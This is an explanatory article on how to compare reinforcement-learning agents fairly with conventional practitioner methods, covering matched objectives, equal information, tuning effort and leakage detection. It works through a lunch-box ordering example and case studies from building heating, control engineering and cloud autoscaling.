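# Comparing reinforcement-learning agents fairly with the methods practitioners use: matched objectives and equal information

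## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have applied it to flying drones, hedging financial options, heating buildings, allocating cloud servers and arranging the components of computer chips. All of these fields already had working methods, so a paper that proposes a learned method often compares it with an older one and reports that the learned method performs better. How much that result means depends on whether both methods were given the same goal and the same inputs, and on what the researchers want to conclude from it.

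### How an agent learns to decide

Suppose a program controls the heating of an office. Every fifteen minutes it reads the state of the building, which consists of the room temperatures, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. It then chooses an action, which is how much heat to supply. The rooms warm up or cool down, and the program receives a reward, perhaps a negative number that falls further below zero as the energy bill and any discomfort increase. The cycle then repeats from the new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. In these comparisons, an agent is a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

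The agent's goal is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Heating the office at six in the morning costs money immediately but benefits the staff only when they arrive at nine. The agent can learn to preheat if γ is close to 1, but would never do so if γ were 0. Nobody tells the agent the correct action, so it has to try different actions to find out which lead to a high return.

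Training an agent on real equipment would be slow and sometimes dangerous, since an untrained agent can leave the staff cold or crash the drone. Most training therefore takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the equipment and its surroundings. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a drone-flying policy on 4,096 simulated drones at once, for a total of 200 million time steps, in about half an hour on one graphics card. Even at a hundred steps a second, a single real drone would have to fly for more than three weeks to collect as much experience. The drawback is that the agent learns whatever works in the simulator, on the tasks and with the reward its designers chose.

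### The methods already in use

A practitioner baseline is the conventional method that competent people in the field would use for the task, configured as they would configure it. The configuration matters as much as the choice of method, because a controller left on its factory settings poorly represents practice if any competent user would have adjusted it.

The baselines in these fields work in different ways. A threshold rule acts when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, as when a cloud operator's rule adds a server once processor load passes 70 per cent. A feedback controller measures the error, which is the distance between the system's current state and its target, and corrects in proportion to that error and often also to its rate of change and accumulated total. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the multipliers in this calculation, called gains. Model predictive control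 uses a mathematical model of the system to find the sequence of actions predicted to best meet the objective over the coming seconds or hours, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

In finance, a hedging formula calculates how many shares to hold so that gains and losses on the shares and an option cancel out when the share price moves slightly. Its inputs are the current share price, the time left until the option expires and an estimate of how much the share price fluctuates. Simulated annealing, which engineers use for layout problems, makes random changes to an arrangement. It keeps every change that improves the objective and some that worsen it, accepting fewer of the latter as the run continues. A human expert works from experience, usually with software tools, and revises a solution until it meets requirements that may never have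 been fully written down.

A single installation can use several of these methods at once, which makes it easy to compare an agent with the wrong one. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes buildings in which low-level feedback controllers hold a temperature, while rules or model predictive control above them set the target temperature. An agent that sets target temperatures leaves the feedback controllers in place, so it should be compared with the schedule or predictive controller that would otherwise have set them.

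### Reward, baseline objective and evaluation metric

Comparing an agent with a conventional method involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The reward is the number that the agent learns to maximise. The baseline objective is what the designers of the conventional method built or tuned it to achieve, whether or not they wrote it as a formula. The evaluation metric is the quantity the evaluator uses to score both methods, and it may equal the reward, the baseline objective or neither.

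A thermostat shows how far apart they can lie. Its objective is to hold a room at, say, 21 °C. Let its rival be an agent with a reward of the kind used in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), which for a single room comes to

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,c(T)$$

where P is the power the system draws and c(T) is the number of degrees by which the temperature T falls outside a band from 20 to 26 °C. Inside the band c(T) is zero. The two λ's are scaling constants, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of energy against comfort.

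On a winter day this agent has no reason to hold 21 °C, because a room at 20 °C incurs no penalty and needs less heat. In the simplest room model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, heat escapes in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 0 °C outside, and we ignore heat from sunshine, people and machines, holding 20 °C takes about 5 per cent less heat than holding 21 °C, as the thermostat does. The agent therefore wins by 5 per cent if the two are scored on energy, the thermostat wins if they are scored on average distance from 21 °C, and they tie if they are scored on time spent outside the 20–26 °C band. Neither system's behaviour changes between the three cases, and turning the thermostat down one degree would have saved the same 5 per cent.

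The weight ω can have a much larger effect. Below 20 °C, each further degree of cooling saves a fixed amount of energy and adds a fixed penalty. If R is the room's thermal resistance and each unit of power supplies one unit of heat, the saving raises the reward by ωλ_E/R and the penalty lowers it by (1−ω)λ_T. The best steady temperature is 20 °C if the penalty is larger, but if the saving is larger, the agent does best to leave the heating off. A modest change in ω, which the designer chooses, can therefore turn an economical agent into a useless one, and someone who looks only at the reward will not see the difference.

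Even designers who want the reward and the metric to agree often cannot use one formula for both. Kunapuli and colleagues point out that a plain success rate may give an agent too little guidance early in training, when it almost never succeeds. Researchers therefore commonly add "shaping" terms that reward partial progress, which makes the reward a proxy for the real goal. The objective for a conventional controller tends to be vaguer still, because engineers often adjust the controller by hand until it behaves well enough. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advises researchers to keep the training reward separate from the measures by which people judge the system, and to report the latter. This helps readers see what each side achieved, but an agent trained on something close to the metric still has an advantage over a controller that nobody tuned for it. Removing that advantage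 requires matching the objectives, which can be done in several ways.

### Two claims that one experiment can support

When an agent beats a baseline, researchers may want to draw one of two conclusions. The first, a system claim, is that one complete system, with its own inputs and goals, serves the user better than another. The second, a method claim, is that learning itself finds better decisions than the conventional method when all else is equal.

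Medical researchers have drawn a similar distinction since the 1960s. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* describes a hypothetical trial by the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch. One group of cancer patients, the control group, receives radiotherapy alone. The other first receives thirty days of a drug meant to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. The right treatment for the control group depends on the question. If the question is whether the drug strengthens the radiation, the control group should also wait until day 31 to start radiotherapy, so that the drug is the only difference, even though nobody would choose that delay for a patient. If the question is which treatment to give the next patient, the control group should start at once, because that is what a doctor would do. Schwartz and Lellouch called the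 first kind of trial explanatory and the second pragmatic.

The same thing happens with the heating. An agent might receive tomorrow's weather forecast and the staff calendar, while the existing thermostat follows a fixed timetable. If the agent cuts the winter bill by 15 per cent with no more cold hours than before, the building's owner has good evidence for the system claim and may reasonably buy the agent. But the method claim has hardly any support, because a model predictive controller with the same forecast and calendar might have saved as much or more. To test the method claim, the evaluator has to give both inputs to a conventional method, even if no building in the area uses one.

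A result can also support the method claim without giving the owner a reason to switch. If an agent repeatedly beats a predictive controller by 2 per cent in trials where both have the same forecast, goal and tuning budget, that is evidence for the method claim. But the owner still does better with the old timetable if the forecast service costs more than the energy it saves.

For a system claim, the comparison has to resemble the user's actual choice. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, ask the same of a pragmatic trial. They say the comparator should be the currently accepted treatment, and the trial should need no more money or staff than an ordinary practice has. They also place explanatory and pragmatic trials on a continuum, which fits tests of agents too. For example, an evaluator may equalise the inputs but leave the tuning as it is in practice, which puts the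 test somewhere in the middle.

Claims about a method are harder to establish. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that races between algorithms show which one is better but not why, because the algorithms differ in too many respects. He wanted controlled experiments in which they differ only in the feature under study. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) also distinguishes, for prediction, between asking which of two algorithms is better and asking which of two fitted models is better. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same procedure can produce agents of quite different quality. A claim about the method therefore needs many training runs, even though a buyer may need only one good agent.

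### What else can differ

Besides the method itself, five things can differ between the two sides, and any of them can create a gap or hide one:

- The objective: a method tuned for one quantity will tend to lose on another to a rival optimised for it, however well it does its own job.
- The information set, meaning everything a method may use at the moment it decides: a forecast or a preview of the route can improve the decisions of a conventional method too, so the side that has it enjoys a lead that learning did not create.
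- The tuning effort: nearly every method has adjustable settings, and the side that received more attention performs closer to its best.
- The training tasks: gains that an engineer chose while a drone hovered may be wrong for fast manoeuvres, and an agent that practised those manoeuvres will then look better than its method deserves.
- The computing budget: more simulated trials, or more calculation time per decision, can buy better decisions, so a win may reflect the hardware.

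Unfair comparisons can arise without bad faith. Kunapuli and colleagues trace the imbalance in drone research to two sets of habits. People who train agents optimise a precise objective on the task they will test, while people who build conventional controllers often tune by hand on easy tasks, partly because a failed experiment can wreck the aircraft. A researcher who follows both customs ends up with an unfair comparison.

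Tuning effort is the hardest of the five to equalise, because the two sides put in different kinds of effort. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), an automatic search may need only tens of experiments to set the parameters of a conventional controller, where general reinforcement learning may need millions. But the search needs so few only because engineers have already built their knowledge into the controller's structure. That can take a great deal of work, so giving both sides the same number of trials would not equalise their effort. For a system claim, a natural standard is the effort that the user's own staff would put in. For a method claim, Hooker doubted that anyone could say how much tuning of a rival's code matches the tuning of one's own. Instead of looking for the fair setting, he proposed running both methods across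 many settings and reporting how performance changes.

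## A worked example: how much of a gap is due to learning

Two of those five differences, the objective and the information set, can produce a large lead on their own. The newsvendor problem, which is about how much stock to order, is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can calculate how much of an agent's lead comes from its objective, its information and learning.

Suppose a shop orders lunch boxes every morning, paying £4 for each and selling them for £8. A box left over at closing time goes in the bin, which wastes the £4 the shop paid. A box too few loses £4 of profit. Each day starts afresh, with no stock carried over. Demand on a given day is

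$$D = 100 + X + e$$

where X is the part that the morning's weather forecast predicts and e is the part that nobody can predict when placing the order. Weather is a realistic choice: *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) lists it among the influences on demand, along with time, location and economic conditions, and warns that ignoring such inputs can lead to inconsistent decisions. Let X and e be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 16 and 12. Their variances add up to 256 + 144 = 400, so a shop that ignores the forecast faces a standard deviation of 20. A shop that uses it faces only the 12 that remain.

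### The expected cost of an order

Let m be the demand the shop expects, given what it knows, and let s be the standard deviation of demand around m. Without the forecast, m is 100 and s is 20; with it, m is 100 + X and s is 12. We can write any order as Q = m + zs, where z is the safety margin in units of s. Demand is m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, so the order differs from demand by s|z − Z| boxes, and each box of that difference costs £4.

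The average miss has two parts. If f and F are the standard normal density and distribution function, the average number of boxes left over, in units of s, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{z}(z-t)\,f(t)\,dt = zF(z)+f(z)$$

because the derivative of f(t) is −t f(t). The same step gives f(z) − z(1 − F(z)) for the average shortage. Adding the two and multiplying by 4s gives the expected daily cost:

$$C = 4s\,\bigl[\,2f(z) + z\,(2F(z)-1)\,\bigr]$$

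In *The Newsvendor problem*, Rossi derives a more general formula in which a leftover unit and a missing unit can have different costs. It reduces to this one when both cost 4. The slope of the bracketed term is 2F(z) − 1, which is zero at z = 0, so the cheapest order is the expected demand, with no safety margin.

### Four baselines and an agent

The shop's existing rule has a different aim. The owner dislikes turning customers away and wants enough stock on 95 per cent of days, which requires a safety margin of z = 1.645. The rule ignores the weather, so the shop orders about 133 boxes every day. On average, it throws away 33 boxes a day and is short by less than half a box.

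An evaluator could change this rule in two ways, by retuning it to minimise cost or by giving it X. The two changes make four versions of the baseline, whose expected daily costs are:

| Baseline objective | Without X (s = 20) | With X (s = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% availability (z = 1.645) | £134.9 | £81.0 |
| Lowest cost (z = 0) | £63.8 | £38.3 |

The bracket in the formula equals 1.687 at z = 1.645 and 0.798 at z = 0, so each entry is 4 × s times one of those two numbers.

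Now suppose a researcher trains an agent that receives X and whose reward is the negative of the day's cost. Training is rarely perfect, so assume the agent's cost is 3 per cent above the lowest possible, or £39.4. A shortfall of this size is realistic, since *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) tested three standard deep reinforcement-learning methods on a harder ordering problem and found costs 2.6 to 6.7 per cent above the optimum.

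The agent is 71 per cent cheaper than the shop's existing rule, and a paper could truthfully report that figure. But the conventional rule with the same goal and forecast as the agent costs £38.3, which is £1.1 less than the agent. All of the agent's advantage over the existing rule therefore comes from its objective and information, and learning made the result slightly worse.

Matching only the objective or only the information would still have left the agent with a large lead. Its costs are 38 per cent lower than those of the baseline that minimises cost without the forecast, and 51 per cent lower than those of the baseline that has the forecast but still aims for 95 per cent availability. A researcher who had given both methods the same inputs might well think the second comparison fair.

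The shop's owner may still have a good reason to buy the agent, if £4 is the right price for a missed sale. The agent would save £95.5 a day compared with the rule now in use, so the system claim holds against that rule. But the owner could save slightly more by ordering 100 + X boxes, which takes one line in a spreadsheet.

### Dividing the gap

How much of the improvement comes from the objective and how much from the information depends on which we change first. Going from the worst baseline to the best saves £96.6 a day. Changing the objective first saves £71.1, and adding the forecast then saves another £25.5. Adding the forecast first saves £54.0, and changing the objective then saves another £42.7. The forecast therefore saves more than twice as much when it is added first.

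This is because the two changes overlap. Under the 95 per cent rule, the safety margin is proportional to the unknown demand, and most of that margin ends up in the bin. The forecast shrinks the margin from 33 boxes to 20, which saves a great deal if the shop keeps a margin. Once the shop has dropped the margin, the forecast can only bring the order closer to demand. Dropping the margin likewise saves less when the forecast has already shrunk it. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one change depends on whether the other has been made. The interaction here is £28.4, which is the difference between £71.1 and £42.7 and also, allowing for rounding, between £54.0 and £25.5.

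Banks face the same difficulty when a forecast of loan losses changes from one year to the next. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts replace the old inputs with new ones, one at a time, and credit each input with the resulting change in the forecast. The credits always add up to the total change, but they can depend materially on the order of replacement, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another (*Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, 2023).

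One remedy is to average over all the orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here there are only two orders:

$$\text{objective: } \frac{71.1+42.7}{2} \approx 56.9 \qquad \text{information: } \frac{54.0+25.5}{2} \approx 39.8$$

(The unrounded shares are 56.88 and 39.75, which add up to 96.63.) With two changes, the average gives each half of the £28.4 interaction. This split is a convention and adds no information about the shop. For an owner who has already decided to minimise cost and is considering whether to pay for a forecast, the relevant figure is the £25.5 that the forecast would save.

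This average does not include the effect of learning. The agent exists in only one version, trained on cost and supplied with X, so only the baseline in the bottom right of the table isolates the effect of learning. To include learning as a third change, the researcher would have to train other agents, such as one that aims for 95 per cent availability without the forecast. Each added difference doubles the number of versions, as Mei and Lin note for their inputs. The five differences listed earlier would require 32 versions, and some combinations might be impossible to run or make no sense.

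In this example, percentages avoid the problem of order because the cost is a product of s and the bracket, though few real problems have costs that factor this way. The forecast cuts the cost by 40 per cent and the change of objective cuts it by 53 per cent, whichever comes first. Learning then raises the cost by 3 per cent. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.473 and 1.03 gives 0.29, which is again a 71 per cent reduction.

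Extra information can also help some methods more than others. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, simulated supply chains under 22 sets of conditions and ran many methods in two versions, a "blind" one that had to infer demand from past sales and an "informed" one that also received details of the current demand pattern. They scored each method by its profit as a percentage of what a planner who knew future demand would earn. Their best learned policy, which was informed, reached about 75 per cent. Stochastic programming, a conventional method that plans against many possible futures, reached 66 per cent blind and 95 per cent informed. The learned policy therefore scored about 9 points higher than blind stochastic programming and about 20 points lower than the informed version.

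The same information added 29 points to stochastic programming but only 9 to a simpler planner that uses only average demand. One agent did 20 points worse with the extra inputs, which Barati and Hu attribute to unstable training. Their comparison isolates the effect of learning less cleanly than the lunch-box example does, because each learned policy had to handle many demand patterns without retraining, while the conventional planner recalculated its plan during each run. The planner also took about 7.7 seconds per simulated run of 30 periods, against 0.23 seconds for the learned policy, which could matter to a company with thousands of products.

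### The same policies scored on availability

So far the metric has been cost, which the agent learned to minimise. If the owner scores the policies on availability instead, both versions of the 95 per cent rule achieve 95 per cent, and both cost-minimising versions achieve 50 per cent, because they order exactly the expected demand and demand exceeds it half the time.

The agent also runs out about 50 per cent of the time if its errors fall evenly on both sides of the best order. At the same cost, an agent that always ordered slightly too much could run out 40 per cent of the time, and one that always ordered slightly too little could run out 60 per cent of the time. In every case the agent runs out far more often than the rule it was supposed to improve on. The policy with the worst cost in the table ties for running out least often.

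Neither metric is wrong in itself. The 95 per cent target would minimise cost if a missed sale were expensive enough, for example because disappointed customers never came back. By the general formula, a missing box would have to cost £76, 19 times as much as a leftover one. At that price the shop's old rule costs £165 a day, while the best of the equal-cost policies, which orders 100 + X, costs £383. Assuming that shortages and leftovers cost the same therefore determines much of the result. The forecast is useful under either assumption, since the 95 per cent rule with X would cost £99 a day at the higher price.

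### A floor under the cost

The figure of £38.3 is also the lowest expected cost that any method can achieve without knowing the future. Whatever the shop knows in the morning, e still has a standard deviation of 12. The formula with s = 12 therefore gives the expected cost that day for any order, and it is never below £38.3, so the average over many days cannot be either. More training or a larger neural network cannot lower this limit.

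An expected cost below the floor is therefore a sign of leakage, the use of information that would not be available at decision time in practice. Suppose the researcher's data file contained the weather recorded at noon instead of the morning forecast, and that this explained a tenth of the variance of e. The lowest possible cost for an agent with that file would be £36.3. An agent 3 per cent above that would cost £37.4, which is still lower than any policy could achieve using only the information available at decision time.

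Even for the best policy, the daily cost varies with a standard deviation of about £29, so an average over 100 days has a standard error of £2.9. An average of £36 over 100 days could easily occur by chance, but over 10,000 simulated days it would lie about eight standard errors below the floor. An agent can also use leaked information and still perform badly enough to stay above the floor. With the noon weather and a shortfall of 6 per cent, the agent would cost £38.5 and go undetected. A cost below the floor is therefore strong evidence of a leak, although a cost above it does little to rule one out. The evaluator must also correctly judge what the agent could legitimately know. If a legitimate input, such as a calendar of local events, predicted part of e, the true floor would be lower.

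In most real problems nobody can calculate the floor exactly, but it may be possible to estimate it. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated it for programs that sort items into two classes. If 70 per cent of informed people would put an item in one class and the rest would put it in the other, even the best classifier will be wrong, on average, 30 per cent of the time on items like it. Averaging these minimum errors over many items gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error rate without training any classifier. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a program with an error rate below this estimate may have overfitted to the test data, meaning that its score reflects peculiarities of the test items that would not recur elsewhere.

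Problems with many linked decisions need more care. An evaluator can easily calculate the best plan in hindsight, but for the lunch boxes that plan costs nothing, since a shop that knew demand would order exactly the right number. A bound of zero can't reveal a leak, because even an agent that knew the whole future couldn't beat it. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes a way to tighten such bounds by letting the planner look ahead but penalizing it for doing so. The penalty must not, on average, count against any policy that doesn't use foresight. A well-chosen penalty moves the bound towards what a policy can achieve without foresight, so an agent using leaked information could fall below it.

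### Where learning could earn a real lead

The matched baseline wins here partly because the shop already knows that demand is normally distributed and how it depends on X, so it needs only to add two numbers. A real shop would have to estimate all this from its records. If it fitted a straight line to 30 days of demand and forecasts, its cost would average about 3.5 per cent above the floor, slightly worse than the agent's 3 per cent. The agent's result would then be respectable, provided that it too had learned from 30 days of records and not from a simulator that already contained the true distribution.

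When demand is not normally distributed, a method that learns orders directly from data might do better than one that assumes a normal distribution, and it need not use reinforcement learning. In *The Big Data Newsvendor*, Ban and Rudin used past demand and related data to choose the order directly, without first estimating the demand distribution. In their application to nurse staffing in a hospital emergency room, including the right inputs cut costs by up to 23 per cent compared with a method that ignored them. A reinforcement-learning agent for this kind of problem should therefore also be compared with a simpler learned rule that uses the same inputs.

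Reinforcement learning has more to offer when today's order affects tomorrow's choices. If boxes kept for a week and deliveries took several days, the shop would have to account for stock on its shelves and on order, and ordering the expected demand would no longer be the best policy. The 2024 study of lost sales covers this kind of problem, with delivery times of two to four periods. A common conventional method is the base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a fixed level. At its best setting, this rule cost 3.7 to 9.9 per cent more than the optimum, and an agent called Rainbow beat it in all six cases. But a version that also caps the size of each order cost only 0.2 to 1.5 per cent more than the optimum and beat Rainbow every time. The capped rule needed an extensive search for its two settings, and an improved agent that exploited known features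 of the problem during training roughly matched the rule's performance.

Other researchers have built what is known about good ordering rules into the agent. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, did so for problems that include perishable goods and a choice between two suppliers, and report that it can make the learned policy more robust on new data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DeepStock, which Alibaba uses to restock products on its Tmall shopping platform. DeepStock's neural network chooses the target level for a base-stock rule, which then calculates the order. With this structure, one training method needed 7 trial configurations instead of 32 to surpass a rival approach.

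DeepStock held less inventory than Alibaba's existing, tuned system while providing the same level of service. This is a stronger result than the lunch-box agent's 71 per cent, because that agent saved money by running out more often. It supports the system claim directly, and would also support the method claim if the old system had received the same inputs.

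## Four ways to match objectives

An evaluator can match objectives in four ways. The first is to hold a competing criterion equal, such as the level of service in the DeepStock comparison. The second is to score both methods on an outside metric that neither was designed to optimize. The third is to retune the baseline to the agent's reward, and the fourth is to retrain the agent on the baseline's objective.

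| Procedure | What a win supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score both on an outside metric | The system claim, if users care about the metric | The metric may lie closer to one side's objective |
| Retune the baseline to the agent's reward | The method claim, for that reward | Nobody may want what the reward measures, or the baseline may have too few settings to pursue it |
| Retrain the agent on the baseline objective | The method claim, for the job practitioners do now | The objective may be unwritten or hard to learn from |
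| Compare at equal levels of a competing criterion, or along the whole trade-off curve | The system claim at the level a user needs, and the method claim if the lead holds along the curve | Other criteria may still be unequal, and a few noisy points may not show the curve |

A building manager might compare the thermostat that holds 21 °C with the agent that lets the room settle at 20 °C by counting complaints from staff, which appear in neither objective. For a manager who cares about complaints, this tests the system claim directly. It reveals little about learning, because the thermostat may draw fewer complaints by keeping the room warmer. Similarly, in drone racing, lap time favours an agent rewarded for speed over a controller designed to follow a set path. When a comparison uses several outside metrics, each side usually wins on some of them, and authors can emphasise the ones that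 suit their case.

Retuning the baseline here means turning the thermostat down to 20 °C. If the agent still wins, that is evidence of a benefit from learning, but only over that baseline. A thermostat with one fixed setting cannot preheat before a cold morning, so an agent could beat it at every setting and still lose to a predictive controller with the same goal. The agent's reward may also be the wrong objective to adopt. A bank gains little from knowing that an agent beats a hedging formula retuned to a risk measure the bank does not use.

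The researcher could instead retrain the agent with a penalty for every degree away from 21 °C and see whether it holds the temperature more steadily than the thermostat does. Practitioners may find a win on this objective more persuasive, since it concerns the job they already do. But engineers who tuned a controller by eye may never have written their objective down. A new reward may also need new training settings, and an agent that keeps the old ones can fail for reasons unrelated to the objective.

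To compare two methods at equal levels, the evaluator adjusts both until they cause the same discomfort, then compares their energy use. Repeating this at many levels traces a trade-off curve for each method. If one method uses less energy at every level of discomfort, it is better whatever weight the user puts on comfort. If the curves cross, the choice depends on that weight. Drawing the curves takes a lot of computation, because each new point on an agent's curve usually requires more training.

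### When two rewards set the same goal

Before retuning or retraining anything, the evaluator needs to know whether the two objectives really differ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if they satisfy

$$R' = \lambda R + \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr], \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where R and R′ are the two rewards for the same step, which leads from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, however the environment behaves.

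Multiplying by λ is harmless because it keeps all returns in the same order, as when a designer counts in pence instead of pounds. The added terms, called potential-based shaping, cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

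Suppose Φ rises by 10 points for each degree of office temperature. With γ close to 1, the agent gains about 10 points for each degree the room warms and loses about 10 for each degree it cools. This may speed up learning without changing the best policy. A bonus for warming with no penalty for cooling would change the best policy, because the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the room cool and heating it again.

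Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless in a task that never ends. It can matter when the agent's behaviour determines how long the task lasts. For example, giving a racing drone a point for every second in the air rewards it for flying slowly. Changing the weight ω between energy and comfort is not harmless, because it multiplies the two terms by different factors. Two heating agents with the same reward formula but different weights can therefore have different goals. Two agents trained on equivalent rewards may still differ in quality, because equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies but training often doesn't reach them.

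Watching a trained agent is an unreliable way to check its reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC to compare rewards directly. It removes the shaping from both rewards and measures the correlation between what remains over a wide range of possible steps. A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent that is optimal for one reward can lose on the other.

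EPIC needs two formulas, and many conventional methods have none. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an expert's ranking of several outcomes with the reward's ranking of them. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of outcomes on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. If all the outcomes start from the same conditions, positive scaling and potential-based shaping don't change the score.

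One of their examples gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so this reward ranks it above a parked car. An expert who would rather leave the car parked disagrees with the reward on that pair but agrees on the other five pairs among these four outcomes, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The pair they disagree on also shows the designer what to fix. In a test on a small artificial task, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at choosing rewards that produced good policies when they could see the score. An evaluator of heating agents could use the same check by asking a building manager to rank several recorded weeks with similar weather.

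### One cost function for both sides

Researchers can also give both sides the same objective from the start. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, did so for four learning algorithms and a conventional linear-quadratic controller. Their test systems were a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor. The shared cost is

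$$J = \int \left(x^{\top} Q\,x + u^{\top} R\,u\right)dt$$

where x contains the state of the system and the accumulated tracking error, u is the control signal, and Q and R set the price of error and of effort. The agents' reward is the negative of the expression in brackets. If the system is linear, the model is exact and nothing limits the control signal, engineers can calculate the controller that minimises J. An agent can then at best tie with it on J.

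The reactor model is linear, yet the agents look better than the controller on several measures. They rose to the target in 0.6 to 2.3 seconds, against 3.9 for the controller, and had about half its squared error. But the controller did not overshoot, while one agent overshot by 34.5 per cent. The controller also used the least effort and tolerated much larger changes in the strength of the system's response. These are all outside metrics. Agyei and colleagues report eleven of them but not J, so a reader cannot tell how well each method met the objective they all shared. *Model Free Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Controller for Setpoint Tracking* (Tavakkoli, Sarhadi and colleagues, 2024) had used the same design for a single algorithm, with twelve outside criteria, and its agent did not win on all of them either.

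The match was not quite complete either. The agents discounted later costs by 1 per cent for every tenth of a second, so a cost ten seconds ahead counted for about 37 per cent of its full value. They also observed the current tracking error, whereas the controller received the accumulated error. The agents could therefore react sooner to a new target, which may explain part of the controller's slow start on the reactor.

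On the two masses, the controller tracked the target most accurately but used two to three times as much effort as the agents. On the underwater vehicle, all four agents had much smaller tracking errors than the controller, whose formula no longer guarantees optimal control because the vehicle is nonlinear. When Agyei and colleagues then limited the rudder's movement and added dynamics missing from the model, the controller became unstable but the agents did not.

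This is the study's best evidence for learning, but the baseline was weak for that test. Agyei and colleagues attribute the failure to windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the rudder is already at its limit. Windup has standard remedies, and a practitioner would probably have used one. They also kept the same Q and R for every system to avoid favouring the controller, so they did not choose the shared cost to suit the task. The main results show the best of five training runs for each agent. They conclude that, on standard regulation tasks, the agents did not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action, the family to which the controller belongs.

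### A rule for adding cloud servers

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, can adjust the number of copies of a program to suit the traffic. It checks the load every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. The usual rule is to multiply the current number of copies by the ratio of measured to target processor load and round up. For example, if the target is 70 per cent and two copies are running at 90 per cent, Kubernetes adds a third.

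Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared this rule with six reinforcement-learning algorithms on six simulated traffic patterns, training each algorithm five times. The rule cost less than every workable agent on all six patterns. The one cheaper algorithm always ran a single copy and was badly overloaded on most patterns. On bursty traffic, the PPO algorithm reduced violations of the service limits by 54 per cent, from 30.0 to 13.7, but cost 24 per cent more than the rule.

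The units of these results need checking first. Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a 15-second step in which response time or the error rate exceeds its limit. A run has 240 steps, but they report as many as 989 violations per run. On one pattern they report 10.8 violations for the rule with no variation between runs, which is impossible for a count of whole steps. The costs are also inconsistent. At the stated price of $0.01 per copy per step, one copy would cost $2.40 for a full run, but the listed figure is $0.0011. The listed costs do rise in proportion to the average number of copies, so the 24 per cent is probably a sound measure of extra capacity. The 54 per cent is less certain because the unit of the violations is unknown.

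The agents' reward, before rescaling, was

$$r = -(0.01\,n + v)$$

where n is the number of copies and v is 1 if the step violates a limit and 0 otherwise. One violation therefore costs as much as running an extra copy for 100 steps, or 25 minutes. Agents trained on this reward should buy a good deal of capacity to avoid violations, so it is unsurprising that they spent more than the rule. Comparing costs alone leaves out the part of the objective that mattered most to them.

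We can estimate who wins on the agents' own reward by converting the listed costs back into copies, pricing those at $0.01 per step and taking the violations at face value. Lower totals are better:

| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Periodic | 5.5 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Variable | 17.8 | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Bursty | 35.5 | 20.5 | 16.2 |
| Steady increase | 7.2 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
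| Sudden spike | 19.6 | 25.6 | 27.4 |

SAC, another of the six algorithms, wins on bursty traffic and on variable traffic, the only pattern the agents trained on. The rule beats every workable agent on the other four patterns, including the sudden spike. According to the abstract, the best agents had fewer violations during the spike, but the results show that the rule had the fewest. PPO's lead on bursty traffic would disappear only if the listed violations overstated the number of violated steps by a factor of about twelve or more.

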